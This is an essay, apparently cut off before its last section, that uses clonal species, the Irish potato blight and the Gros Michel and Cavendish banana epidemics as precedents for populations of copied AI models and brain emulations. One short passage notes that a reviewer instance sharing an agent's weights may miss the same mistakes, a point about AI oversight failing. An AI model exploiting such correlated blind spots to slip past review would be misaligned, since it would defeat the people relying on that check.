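# Clonal species, crop monocultures and the Red Queen as precedents for copied minds

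## Clones, copied minds and why uniformity might matter

A clone is an organism that is genetically identical to its parent, apart from new mutations. The word also refers to the whole set of such organisms, so a botanist may call all the plants of one potato variety a single clone. Potatoes grow from tubers and bananas from shoots off an older plant, and some snails, fish and crayfish produce young that carry only their mother's genes. An organism's genotype is the set of gene variants it carries. A monoculture is a population in which nearly all members share one genotype.

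Clonal populations have had very different fates. Some collapsed when a single disease struck (the potato blight behind the Irish famine of the 1840s is the usual example), some weakened slowly over many generations, and some have lasted and spread. Computers can run thousands of identical instances of an AI model, and if engineers ever emulate human brains in software, those emulations could be copied in the same way. Nobody has long experience with copied minds, so what farmers and biologists have learned from copied organisms may be relevant.

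### Sex, recombination and the cost of sons

Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. When a sexual female makes an egg, the two copies exchange stretches of DNA, and one reshuffled chromosome of each pair goes into the egg. This reshuffling of gene variants, called recombination, also happens when males make sperm, so every fertilised egg combines two new mixtures. A female with two different variants at each of just ten independently inherited genes can make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, genetically different eggs. An asexual mother passes her whole genotype to her daughters without reshuffling it, so they inherit both its good and its bad combinations.

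A population can reproduce asexually and still be varied. In the New Zealand mud snail *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, clonal females live beside sexual ones, and new clones keep arising by mutation from the local sexual snails. The asexual snails in a lake therefore belong to many distinct clones.

Most animals and plants reproduce sexually, even though cloning should let them multiply faster. In the 1970s the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith showed how large the advantage of cloning should be. Suppose that a sexual female and a clonal female each raise four young. The sexual female has two sons and two daughters, while the clonal female has four daughters. Only daughters bear young, so the clonal line has twice as many mothers in the next generation. If all else is equal, a mutation that causes cloning should double its share of the population every generation for as long as it is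 rare. If one clonal female starts among a million sexual females, there is about one clonal female for every thousand sexual ones after ten generations, and the two are about equal in number after twenty. Unless something stops the clones, they outnumber sexual females by more than 130 to one after another seven generations.

The clones' share of the population cannot keep doubling, since it cannot pass 100 per cent. Gibson, Delph and Lively (2017), in *The two‐fold cost of sex*, worked out the general rule. If *q* is the clones' present share and *c* is the cost of sex, their share in the next generation is *cq* / (1 + *q*(*c* − 1)). With *c* = 2, the share almost exactly doubles when *q* is very small, but grows only 1.54-fold when *q* is 30 per cent. The ratio of clones to the rest of the population still doubles each generation, which is why the count of twenty generations holds.

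Gibson and colleagues also measured the cost in wild snails. In each of four years they stocked six outdoor tanks with 800 young snails each and left them for a year to mature and breed. They told clones from sexual snails by genome size, because the clones generally carry three sets of chromosomes instead of two. The clones' share rose 1.60-fold from parents to offspring, from a starting point of 29 per cent. Using these results, the formula gave a cost of 2.14, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.81 to 2.55, which includes Maynard Smith's figure of two.

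The tanks had no water birds, which the snails' main parasites, flatworms that sterilise them, need to complete their life cycle. The researchers also left the few snails that had arrived infected out of their counts. In the lake, where the parasites are present, sexual snails still made up about 71 per cent of the juveniles that the team collected, and they have persisted there through some twenty years of study. Something seems to be keeping the clones from replacing them. One possible explanation is the Red Queen hypothesis, the idea that constantly adapting parasites do more harm to common genotypes and so keep sex advantageous despite its drawbacks.

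The cost is not always two, though, because it depends on how many sons the sexual females produce and on whether clonal females raise as many surviving young. Among adult sexual snails in the tanks, 61 per cent were female. If mothers bear daughters in that proportion, the cost of males falls to 1.64, and the lone clone needs 28 generations to catch up. Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2016), in *A female-biased sex ratio reduces the twofold cost of sex*, found a cost below two in thrips, tiny insects whose sexual strain produces more daughters than sons where it lives alongside an asexual strain. Becoming asexual can also damage fertility. In an earlier review that Gibson and colleagues cite, clonal females matched sexual ones in only five of ten cases. These corrections make the puzzle smaller but don't remove it, because even a small advantage compounds. At a cost of 1.1, the clone would still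 catch up after 145 generations, which is a very short time in the life of a species.

### One strain, ten genotypes

Disease might stop her. If every plant in a field has the same genotype, a strain of fungus that can infect one can infect them all. If each infected plant infects six others, one case becomes 6, then 36, then 216, and the outbreak slows only when healthy plants run short. Now suppose a field is planted just as densely with an even mixture of ten genotypes, and the strain can infect only one of them. Spores from each infected plant still reach six others, but on average only 0.6 of those can catch the disease. A hundred infected plants infect 60 more, those infect 36, and those infect about 22. The outbreak dies out after infecting roughly 250 plants, including the first hundred.

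Lively (2016) gives the general form in *Coevolutionary Epidemiology*. In a field where every plant is susceptible, each case infects *B* others on average. If the field instead holds *H* equally common genotypes, and each strain can infect only the genotype it matches, that average is *B*/*H*. An outbreak grows when the average is above one, so if *B* is six, six genotypes hold it level and seven are enough to stop it.

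The example depends on its assumptions, and real fields break all of them at some point. It assumes that contact is random. If a farmer planted the ten genotypes in ten separate blocks, each plant would have neighbours like itself, and the strain could spread through its own block almost as fast as through the uniform field. It also assumes that both fields have the same density, so that the number of contacts stays at six. A thinly planted monoculture might be safer than a crowded mixture. The example further assumes a single strain that can infect only one genotype. A strain able to infect two of the ten would cause 1.2 infections per case and spread. The original strain would also spread if its one genotype made up 40 per cent of the field, since each case would then cause 2.4 infections. Finally, the field must be large enough that early cases do not use up the susceptible plants.

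Parasite strains also evolve, and in Lively's model those that match the most common host genotype leave the most descendants, which raises the average above *B*/*H*. Lively simulated this by adding a single clone, with the usual twofold advantage, to a sexual population of nine genotypes in which each case was causing barely more than one new infection. The clone's spread made the population more uniform, and infections per case rose more than sixfold. The clone then declined, and the population settled into a mixture of sexual and asexual hosts.

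The result can reverse if hosts resist a strain only when they match it, a case Lively also considered. Each genotype is then protected against one strain and open to the rest, and the average becomes *B*(1 − 1/*H*). With *B* at six, two genotypes give 3 infections per case and ten give 5.4, so added diversity helps the parasite. Lively treats the two versions as ends of a range, neither strictly true, and thinks the sparse evidence leans towards the one in which diversity protects. *Genetic resistance and specificity in sister taxa of Daphnia* discusses an argument by the biologists van Baalen and Beekman that a diverse host population is also open to a larger range of parasites, which can reduce the benefit of slowing each one.

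The comparison between the two fields assumed that the fungus matched the uniform crop. Suppose instead that the farmer picks one of the ten genotypes blindly and the strain is equally likely to match any of them. The uniform field then escapes completely nine times in ten and loses nearly everything one time in ten, while the mixed field has a small outbreak every time. Averaged over many seasons, the first infected plant passes the disease to 0.6 others in either field, but the losses differ greatly because an outbreak that starts above the threshold keeps growing. A farmer who plants a uniform crop every season will probably suffer the large loss eventually, since with a one-in-ten risk each season, the chance of getting through twenty seasons untouched is about 12 per cent.

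### Copied minds

A copied mind is a mind stored as data, which a computer can run as many identical instances. The term applies whether or not the mind is conscious, and it includes existing AI models and hypothetical emulations of human brains.

An AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. After training, a company can load the same weights onto as many machines as it can afford. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions, all using the model Claude Mythos 5. An agent here is an instance of the model that works through a task on its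 own. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it.

Those agents were copies, but they had different tasks and read different stretches of data. One of them made the discovery while following a side path, when it noticed a repeating pattern beside an unusual gene. They all shared whatever the weights fixed, including any blind spots. A reviewer with the same weights as the agent it reviews may tend to miss exactly the mistakes that agent tends to make. For such a population, the equivalent of the fungus would be an input that makes all the instances fail for the same reason.

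In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tries to work out in detail what a society of emulated brains would be like. He imagines engineers scanning a human brain and running a model of its connections on a computer. The result, an "em", would have the habits and skills of the person scanned. A copy of an em would start with exactly the same memories as the original, and the two would then diverge as their experiences differed. Employers would have little reason to copy anyone but the best. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a company with a thousand openings for programmers could find one very good programmer and copy her a thousand times.

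Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that most ems would descend from "a few hundred humans". In his book, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. If a trillion ems descended from 500 people, each person would have two billion copies on average. Hanson also expects brains to remain so poorly understood that people could make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an em, so an inherited weakness might be hard to remove. He assumed in the book that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but AI models came first and ems remain a thought experiment.

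A few hundred clans would be many more than the ten genotypes in the field, but may still be too few to stop some threats. A threat that worked on only one of 300 equally common clans would need more than 300 contacts per case to spread, which is a lot for a fungus but not for a message on a computer network. All the clans would also have human brains, so the differences between them would give no protection against a threat that exploited something common to human minds.

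### Cause or accompaniment

The same formula also shows that a uniform crop can die for reasons other than its uniformity. If the fungus can infect all ten genotypes, each case causes six more in the mixed field, just as in the uniform one, and both crops die. The death of a monoculture is therefore not enough to show that uniformity caused it. One would also need to know whether other genotypes that growers could have planted would have resisted the disease, and whether growing enough of them in the same field would have slowed its spread.

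Crop epidemics rarely show the effect of uniformity alone, because other causes are often present too. Growers who plant one variety often plant it densely and over wide areas, and the people who eat it may have no other food. Bad weather or a newly introduced pathogen can harm varied and uniform crops alike. The record is also biased, since monocultures that stay healthy get less attention from historians. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, observe that people often accept the protective effect of diversity at face value because of notorious crop epidemics. Their pooled analysis of 102 studies found that diversity did protect hosts, but the strength of the effect varied considerably between settings. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, reanalysed 211 results from outside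 the plant literature and argues that diversity seems to protect only against parasites that infect a single host species.

A clonal population may thrive because uniformity does not harm it, or because the enemy that would exploit its uniformity has not yet arrived. The failures of copied minds can be ambiguous in a similar way. If a thousand instances of one model all fail on the same day, the cause may be their shared weights or an input that would have defeated any model.

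## The Irish potato blight, 1845 to 1852

Farmers rarely grow potatoes from true seed. They save some tubers from one harvest and plant them the next spring, so all plants of a variety belong to the same clone. Potatoes can also reproduce sexually, which is how breeders create new varieties. Tubers then copy a variety almost unchanged for as long as anyone keeps planting them.

The Lumper, the potato variety associated with the Irish famine, came from Scotland early in the nineteenth century. In *The Lumper Indicted*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda attributes its spread to high yields, reliability and tolerance of poor soil. It was watery and dull. Tests in the 1830s imply that it was about 21 per cent dry matter, against 28 per cent for a premium variety called the Apple. In Waterford in 1834, the English radical William Cobbett heard that labourers who dug Apple potatoes for an employer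 had to dig Lumpers from another field for their own meals. Still, before 1845 the Lumper usually gave them enough calories.

Late blight, a disease new to Europe, reached Irish potato fields in the late summer of 1845. It is caused by *Phytophthora infestans*, a microbe that grows and spreads like a fungus but belongs to a different group, the oomycetes. It attacks leaves, stems and tubers and can destroy the whole crop. According to Ó Gráda's *Ireland's Great Famine*, the blight destroyed about a third of the 1845 crop and nearly all of the 1846 crop, eased in 1847, and then ruined most of the 1848 harvest.

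Growing potatoes from tubers made recovery harder, because families ate the same tubers they needed for planting. Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda judge in *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850* that the 1846 harvest supplied barely enough tubers to plant the next crop, if that. Griffin, Bourke and colleagues (2022) report that Irish farmers grew potatoes on only 258,000 hectares in 1848, far less than before the famine, because they lacked both seed tubers and confidence in the crop.

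About a million people died, roughly one in eight. Most died of typhus, dysentery and other infections that spread among hungry people, rather than of starvation itself. Some western counties lost a quarter of their inhabitants, while Down and Wexford on the east coast lost very few. Deaths, emigration and a fall in births cut the population by about a fifth in four years.

### The blight was a clone too

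Some of the blighted leaves that nineteenth-century botanists pressed and dried still hold DNA from both the potato and the microbe. In *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013) sequenced 11 such samples, collected in Europe and North America between 1845 and 1896, and compared them with 15 modern strains. All the old samples belonged to one lineage, which the team named HERB-1. In their mitochondrial DNA, a small genome separate from the main chromosomes, any two old samples differed at an average of 0.2 positions, compared with 3.9 for modern strains of the same broad type. One clone of the pathogen had spread across two continents and lasted at least fifty years with little change.

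Saville, Martin and Ristaino (2016), in *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage*, examined 183 old and recent samples, but read only short stretches of DNA from each. All the historic specimens from the United States and Europe fell into a single group, named FAM-1, which is essentially the same famine lineage as HERB-1, identified by a different method. The American specimens included many slightly different FAM-1 genotypes, which a century of mutation could explain. FAM-1 survived in the United States for almost a hundred years, until another clone, US-1, displaced it in the middle of the twentieth century. Biologists had once assumed that US-1 caused the famine, but Yoshida and colleagues found that it is a sister of HERB-1 and not a descendant.

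*P. infestans* can reproduce sexually only when two mating types meet, and nobody reported the second type in Ireland until the early 1990s. The famine lineage spread across Europe by reproducing asexually. A blighted plant releases huge numbers of spores within days, so even an asexual pathogen produces many mutants in a season, while a potato variety planted from tubers barely changes genetically.

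Biologists still dispute where the famine clone came from. The traditional candidate is the Toluca Valley in Mexico, where *P. infestans* reproduces sexually, varies widely and lives beside two closely related species. Coomber, Saville and colleagues (2025) compared 69 genomes from *P. infestans* and its six closest relatives in *A pangenome analysis reveals the center of origin and evolutionary history*, and argue for the Andes. They estimate that the two Mexican relatives split off about 5,000 years ago, while two Andean species are so close to *P. infestans* that several methods could not cleanly separate them. They also found much more gene flow between *P. infestans* and the Andean species than between it and one of the Mexican ones. The Boyce Thompson Institute's *Unraveling the origin and global spread of the potato blight pathogen* describes a separate analysis of 1,706 samples that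 puts the origin in Peru. The Andean case now looks stronger, but it rests on inference from family trees. The oldest South American specimen in Saville's collection dates from 1913, so the collection cannot show directly what was infecting Andean potatoes before the famine.

Whether the blight came from the Andes or Mexico affects how one interprets the disaster, because the potato itself comes from the Andes. If the blight does too, European potatoes had probably benefited for more than two centuries from enemy release, the advantage a species gains when it reaches a place without its usual enemies, until the disease arrived. If the blight came from Mexico, European potatoes were exposed to a pathogen that had evolved on their wild relatives. In either case, their long success in Europe was little evidence that they could withstand it.

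### Many varieties, little resistance

Ó Gráda accepts that the Lumper had become dominant by the 1840s, but it was far from the only potato in Ireland. His evidence complicates the familiar story, borrowed by writers on software security, that the Irish relied entirely on one potato and its uniformity doomed it. In 1812 one account claimed that each county had its own favourite variety. Nearly all of the more than 1,500 witnesses at an official inquiry of 1835–6 mentioned potatoes as the main food, but only 21 complained specifically about the kind that local people ate, and nine of those complaints came from Galway and Mayo, in the west. When the Irish Folklore Commission collected memories of the famine in 1945–6, people named Thistlewhippers, Skerry Blues, Millers' Thumbs and many others, and seldom mentioned the Lumper. Ó Gráda warns that some of these varieties may date from after the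 famine, and that one potato may have had different names in different counties.

Ó Gráda points out that every variety the Irish commonly sowed succumbed to the blight. Mixing them in one field could not have slowed the disease much, because none resisted it well enough.

DNA from the potatoes supports the same conclusion. In *Evolution of Phytophthora infestans on its potato host*, Coomber, Saville and Ristaino sequenced resistance genes from 29 dried specimens collected between 1845 and 1954. The plants were not all one clone, and the potatoes from the famine period and the years just after it were more diverse than earlier writers had thought. This is weak evidence about Irish fields, because only two of the specimens came from Ireland. Every specimen was also a diseased leaf, so the collection was unlikely to include plants that had resisted the blight.

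A resistance gene allows a potato to detect one of the proteins that the blight puts into its cells and mount a defence that stops the infection. The blight spreads unchecked through a plant that has no gene to detect any of these proteins. Yoshida and colleagues found that HERB-1 carried versions of several such proteins that resistance genes from a wild Mexican potato, *Solanum demissum*, can detect. They searched the potato DNA in the old leaves for one of these genes, R3a, but found only related genes with different sequences.

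Irish potatoes lacked resistance to the blight. More varieties from the same European stock would probably have been susceptible too, but a single clone with the right gene might have saved the crop, at least for a few years. Nobody in Ireland had such a clone, because only a fraction of the potato's diversity had crossed the Atlantic. Breeders needed decades to produce even a partly resistant variety, the Champion, which survived a bad outbreak in 1879.

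### Crop failure and famine

Blight struck much of northern Europe in the same years, with very different consequences. Vanhaute and colleagues bring together estimates for several countries.

| | Potatoes eaten per person per day before the blight | Fall in potato yield, 1845 | Fall in potato yield, 1846 | Deaths in 1847 compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2.1 kg | about 30% | about 88% | more than three times as high |
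| Belgium | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% | 30% higher |
| Netherlands | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% | 32% higher |
| Prussia | 1.0–1.1 kg | no figure | 47% | about 40% higher |

In 1845 Belgium lost a far larger share of its potatoes than Ireland did, and about half of its rye failed in 1846. Yet Belgium had perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 excess deaths from 1846 to 1848, about one per cent of its population.

Diet accounts for much of the gap. If people lost potatoes in proportion to the fall in yield, the Irish harvest of 1846 left the average person short by about 1.8 kilograms a day, and the Belgian harvest of 1845 by about half a kilogram. The shortfall was worse for the poorest third of the Irish, who lived almost entirely on potatoes. A man in this group ate four to five kilograms a day for most of the year. Income per head in Ireland was about half that in the rest of the United Kingdom, and potatoes were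 already the cheapest food, so when the crop failed, poor families had nothing cheaper to turn to.

The Scottish Highlands are the most telling comparison. Highlanders ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish and lost about 80 per cent of the crop in 1846, but deaths rose only from late 1846 to early 1847. Vanhaute and colleagues report that this was because fewer people were at risk, Highland farming depended less on one crop, people could find work in the industrial Lowlands, and landlords and the Free Church of Scotland sent help quickly.

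Governments also responded differently. Belgium banned food exports in September 1845, and its imports of bread grain doubled and then tripled. In the worst-hit parts of Flanders, about two-fifths of the people received some local aid. In Ireland, the British government first relied on public works, which employed 700,000 people at their peak in early 1847 but paid too little and often missed the neediest. Soup kitchens then fed three million people a day, and deaths seemed to fall while the kitchens were open. Later that year the government shifted most of the burden to workhouses, which could not cope, and about a quarter of the famine's excess deaths took place inside them.

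Historians disagree about how many lives a better policy could have saved. Some hold that the shortage was too large for any government of the time to cover. Ó Gráda accepts that the crisis was extreme but thinks the government's obsession with economy "cannot but have increased the death rate". The Irish failure lasted longer than the Belgian one, so the comparison is inexact. Even so, Belgium and the Highlands show that losing most of a potato crop did not have to kill an eighth of the population. Any harm that uniformity did in Ireland came mainly from uniformity of diet.

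### Resistance genes and their defeat

Early in the twentieth century breeders began crossing cultivated potatoes with *S. demissum*, and they eventually identified 11 resistance genes in it. Each gene works only against certain races of the blight, which are variants defined by the host varieties they can infect. The blight can infect plants that carry a resistance gene if a mutation alters or silences the blight protein that the gene detects. The more widely farmers plant a resistant variety, the greater the advantage of such a mutation. The Red Queen hypothesis describes the same kind of contest between host and parasite, but here breeders supply the new host genotypes.

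The pathogen quickly overcame most of these resistant varieties. The potato breeder Redcliffe Salaman saw blight on some of his "immune" seedlings in 1932, and a worse attack in 1936. Stewart, Bradshaw and Mackay's *Assessing potato germplasm for resistance to late blight* describes the variety Pentland Dell, which carried three resistance genes and was immune when it went on sale in 1961. New races infected it extensively six years later. Combining genes should help because a spore would need several rare mutations at once, but a strain that has already adapted to one of the genes needs fewer.

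The famine lineage may have been able to escape the gene R1 decades before anyone bred R1 into a crop. Coomber and colleagues studied dried leaves and found that the lineage had a form of one protein that escapes R1, but Yoshida and colleagues had concluded that R1 would have detected HERB-1. Both teams agree that R2 and R3a should have detected the famine strain, though neither could test this on a living sample.

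After these failures many breeders turned to "field resistance", which slows the disease without stopping it. More recently, potatoes engineered to carry several resistance genes from different wild species have done well in African field trials. Most commercial varieties remain susceptible, and growers protect them with fungicides. Ireland still relies heavily on one clone, Rooster, which covered about 58 per cent of the country's potato land in 2019, according to Griffin and colleagues. But Irish farmers spray it, and few people depend on it for survival.

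Clones of the blight still dominate much of Europe. The monitoring network EuroBlight (2026) reports that over 13 years they have prevailed in the west and south, while genetically diverse populations have been more common in the north and east. *EuroBlight final data release, 2025* (Hansen, Kessel and Cooke, 2026) analysed more than 1,700 samples from 27 countries. One clone, EU36, made up 31 per cent of them, down from 52 per cent in 2024, though a dry season left few samples from some of the regions where it is common. Two other clones, EU43 and EU46, together made up 17 per cent, and genetically diverse types 36 per cent.

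A clone can also become less common when farmers change their methods. EU37, which resists the fungicide fluazinam, reached 14 per cent of samples in 2017 and 2018 but fell to 1 per cent after growers changed how they used it. Some isolates of EU36 can now infect potatoes that carry one or two resistance genes. Another clone, EU47, made up less than 1 per cent of samples in 2025, when collectors found it only in Switzerland and mainly on varieties with specific resistance to blight.

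## The Gros Michel banana and its replacement by the Cavendish

Potato breeders can use true seed to produce new varieties, but this is harder for banana breeders because the bananas people eat are almost all seedless. Wild bananas have two sets of chromosomes and produce seeds. Most edible varieties have three sets, which cannot pair evenly when the plant makes eggs or pollen, so the plant is sterile or nearly so. Its fruit still grows without fertilisation. Farmers in Southeast Asia kept and spread such plants thousands of years ago.

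Growers multiply a banana plant by cutting off a sucker, a shoot that rises from the underground stem, and planting it elsewhere. Since the early 1970s, laboratories have also raised plantlets from small pieces of tissue. *Worse Comes to Worst* (Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues, 2015) points out that this method lets companies cover vast areas with genetically identical plants.

### One variety for the whole trade

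The Gros Michel banana entered the written record around 1830, when the French botanist Jean François Pouyat noticed it on Martinique and took a specimen to Jamaica, where he had a coffee plantation. Growers later carried it from Jamaica to Central America. Soluri (2008), in *Consumo de massas, biodiversidade e fitomelhoramento da banana de exportação*, explains that the export trade settled on it because its thick peel and compact bunches survived the voyage to the United States and customers there liked the large yellow fruit. Other varieties occasionally reached American ports, but shippers and customers judged them against the Gros Michel, which was practically the only variety on sale in the United States for about seventy years.

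American banana imports grew from 12 million bunches in 1892 to 65 million in 1929. By 1926 the United Fruit Company, the largest exporter, had 70,000 hectares of bananas in production, and nearly every hectare contained only Gros Michel and weeds.

### A fungus that stays in the soil

Growers in Costa Rica and Panama began to see their plants wilt in the 1890s. The soil fungus *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense* causes this wilt, known as Panama disease or Fusarium wilt. *Fusarium Tropical Race 4 in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Munhoz, Vargas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the fungus enters through the small secondary roots, then colonises and destroys the vessels that carry water and nutrients up the plant. The oldest leaves turn yellow and wilt first, the younger ones follow, and the plant dies without bearing normal fruit. The fungus can also multiply in other plants, and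 its spores can survive in soil without bananas for up to 30 years.

Unlike the outbreak in the mixed field described earlier, Panama disease may not die out for good, because its spores can survive until the next planting. A farmer who clears the dead plants and replants the same variety a few years later will probably lose that crop too.

Propagation by suckers made the epidemic worse because infected suckers can look healthy. According to *Panama Disease* (Ploetz, 2005), the Australian investigator J. Bancroft had already recognised in 1876 that a healthy-looking sucker could carry the fungus inside it. Companies brought the disease to new land by planting infected suckers. The fungus also spread in irrigation water and in soil on boots and tools.

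Between 1940 and 1960 growers lost 30,000 hectares in the Ulúa Valley of Honduras. Operations of 4,000 hectares in Suriname and 6,000 hectares around Quepos in Costa Rica failed completely within a decade. Ploetz estimates the damage up to 1960 at about $400 million, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars, not counting lost jobs or abandoned villages.

The companies responded mainly by cutting down more rainforest, planting Gros Michel in the fresh soil and leaving when the disease caught up. In the worst areas, a plantation's life fell from fifteen or twenty years to less than five. United Fruit also surveyed its soils for a type that would reliably hold the fungus back, but found none. After the Second World War it flooded more than 10,000 hectares in Panama and Honduras to drown the fungus. The flooding killed more of the competing microbes than of the fungus, which soon recolonised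 the soil. By the 1950s most of the best banana land was infested and uninfested land was becoming scarce.

Small farmers in Costa Rica and Jamaica, who mixed several crops on their plots, lost their bananas more slowly than plantations did. This is some evidence that variety helps, but the farmers' plots were also farther apart than plantation blocks, so distance may explain part of the difference.

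### From one clone to another

Bananas that resisted the disease existed throughout these decades, including the Cavendish group, a set of clones that differ from one another by a few mutations. In 1910 United Fruit offered one of them to the Dutch government in Suriname. A modest amount reached the American market before the company declared the fruit unsaleable because it kept badly and ripened unevenly. In the 1920s companies tried another Cavendish, the Lacatan, but buyers rejected it too.

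Soluri describes several dozen squatters who in 1927 occupied land near La Masica, Honduras, that the Standard Fruit Company had abandoned because of Panama disease. They wanted to grow the Lacatan banana and offered to sell the crop to Standard Fruit if the company could find a market for it. In the same decade, United Fruit's researchers tested more than 150 varieties and identified Cavendish types that resisted the disease and yielded well. United Fruit shelved the work because the fruit bruised easily and would have to be shipped in boxes.

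Breeding did not quickly solve the problem either. In the second part of the review, Ploetz writes that breeders in Trinidad released a hybrid called I.C.2 in 1928 as a resistant replacement for Gros Michel. It later succumbed in Honduras because the breeders had not allowed for variation in the fungus.

Standard Fruit, a much smaller company than United, started growing Cavendish on a large scale in Central America in 1956. *The past, present and future of Fusarium wilt of banana* (García-Bastidas, Drenth and Kema, 2024) dates United's switch to 1965, though other accounts put it in 1962. By then United had lost its dominance of the American market.

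Replacing the Gros Michel with the Cavendish changed almost every step between the field and the shop. Workers had loaded Gros Michel onto trains and ships as whole bunches, and shopkeepers cut off the fruit as they sold it. Cavendish bunches travel from the field on overhead cableways. Workers cut them into hands, wash off the sap that would stain the peel, spray the fruit with fungicide and pack it in boxes, usually within 48 hours of the ship's departure. The companies also had to change their refrigeration and ripen the fruit near its markets.

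Irish farmers in 1845 had no resistant potato to plant, but banana growers did have a resistant clone, so their losses owed much more to the choice of a single variety. The industry replaced Gros Michel with another clone, Cavendish, and planted it just as uniformly in the same soils where Gros Michel had died. Cavendish's resistance to the old strains has lasted for over a century, according to García-Bastidas and colleagues. A monoculture of a resistant plant can do very well as long as the pathogen doesn't change.

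### Tropical Race 4

Cavendish plants in Taiwan were wilting in 1968. Researchers identified the cause only in 1994, as a strain now called Tropical Race 4, or TR4. The older strains that killed Gros Michel belong to race 1. Other strains had sometimes harmed Cavendish where winters were cool or soil was poor, but TR4 kills healthy plants in good tropical conditions.

In the 1990s TR4 destroyed Cavendish plantations in Indonesia and Malaysia and reached northern Australia. It also spread through southern China and the Philippines. In 2013 Jordan reported the first case outside Southeast Asia and its neighbours. TR4 also appeared in Mozambique, on a 9,000-hectare farm that investors had set up to supply the Middle East. Nobody knows exactly how it got there, but García-Bastidas and colleagues think people carried it, because such farms recruit experienced staff from other banana-growing countries.

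Colombia detected TR4 in August 2019. By 2024 it had spread from three farms to 20, some of them more than 150 kilometres from the first outbreaks. Peru detected it in 2021, and monthly outbreaks there rose from nine to 50 between April and July 2023, after a cyclone flooded infested land. Venezuela found it in 2023, in plantains as well as Cavendish.

Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, reported a suspected TR4 outbreak in September 2025 on a seven-hectare farm in the southern province of El Oro. Laboratory tests confirmed it that December, according to *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed* (2026), a notice from EPPO, the plant-health organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean. *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates contingency plan* reports a second case in July 2026, on a property bordering the first farm. Both outbreaks were still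 being monitored in late September, when *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%* (Agualongo Cruz, 2026) gave the official compliance rate on monitored farms as 96.75%. However, in an interview with Zumba (2026), *Freddy Magdama*, the specialist Freddy Magdama described failures in the containment effort and warned that El Niño could speed the spread.

### An old enemy or a new one

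TR4 seems to have a separate origin from the strains that killed Gros Michel. It does not appear to be a race 1 mutant that adapted to Cavendish, as one might expect from the way new races of potato blight overcame resistant varieties within a few years. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accessory genes in tropical race 4 contributed to the recent resurgence*, compared the genomes of 35 strains from banana-growing regions around the world and found three populations. One contained every race 4 strain, including TR4. The other two consisted of race 1 and race 2 strains, which were closer to fungi that attack other crops.

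Races are classified by which bananas they make ill, not by how the strains are related. Munhoz and colleagues note that some strains count as race 1 in the tropics and as race 4 in the subtropics, where they can infect Cavendish. TR4's separate ancestry does not depend on these labels.

Ma and colleagues also looked for what makes TR4 so damaging. They exposed it and a race 1 strain to a hormone that plants use in defence. TR4 responded with a burst of nitric oxide, about 4.5 times its usual level, and race 1 did not. The team thinks the burst weakens the banana's defences. TR4 also caused milder disease when they deleted either of two genes for proteins that the fungus secretes into the plant.

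Bananas and the fungi that infect them are most diverse in Southeast Asia, and TR4 probably arose in Indonesia. Plantations in the Americas had benefited from a form of enemy release, because a strain able to kill Cavendish in good growing conditions already existed but had not reached them.

The TR4 epidemic is clonal, like the potato blight of the 1840s. Ordonez and colleagues sequenced samples from Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan and the Philippines, found that they differed from a reference strain at only about 0.01 per cent of genome positions, and concluded that a single clone had spread between continents. The clone has diversified a little since. *New Geographical Insights of the Latest Expansion of Fusarium oxysporum f.sp. cubense* distinguishes three closely related branches across Asia and the Middle East, and the Peruvian and Colombian strains differ enough to suggest separate introductions.

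TR4's uniformity could help growers, since a banana that resists one sample should resist most others. But Ma and colleagues tested strains from a sister group, VCG 0121, and found that they made Cavendish almost exactly as ill as TR4 did, so a new variety would have to resist those strains too.

### Quarantine and resistant bananas

No treatment cures an infected plant or reliably cleans infested soil, so governments try to keep the fungus out and isolate farms where it appears. García-Bastidas and colleagues judge that these measures have failed for susceptible varieties. In their own Australian example, however, TR4 reached Queensland's main banana region in 2015, and eight years later officials had found it on only seven farms. Peru, where plots are small and farmers irrigate by flooding, had more than 400 outbreaks in under three years. The two counts measure different things, but strict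 controls probably slowed the spread in Queensland.

Growers in Taiwan have used Cavendish plants with chance mutations that arose in tissue culture. Ordonez and colleagues consider these plants only partly resistant and a poor fit for the market. Resistance can also fail when a plant is grown somewhere new. Ploetz describes a Cavendish line, produced by Australian researchers through irradiation, that resisted race 4 in Queensland but succumbed to it in a trial plot in Taiwan.

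Genetic engineering avoids the need for seed. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology inserted a gene called RGA2, from a wild Southeast Asian banana, into Cavendish. QUT's *Saving Cavendish* (2017) reports that one line stayed free of TR4 in a trial on heavily infested soil, and three others showed strong resistance. The British company Tropic is using gene editing, which changes a plant's existing DNA. AgFunderNews' *Tropic bags $105m to scale gene-edited bananas, deploy TR4 resistant bananas* describes Tropic's plan to establish a mother plantation and supply growers with resistant Cavendish from 2027. Resistance over many years and in many countries has yet to be demonstrated.

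These projects would keep the familiar fruit and the equipment built around it. If they succeed, the industry will have replaced a clone with a slightly altered copy, and will again depend on the resistance of one plant. Crossing wild bananas to produce several new varieties would spread the risk, but it takes longer and the new bananas may not taste or travel like Cavendish.

### Why growers stay with one clone

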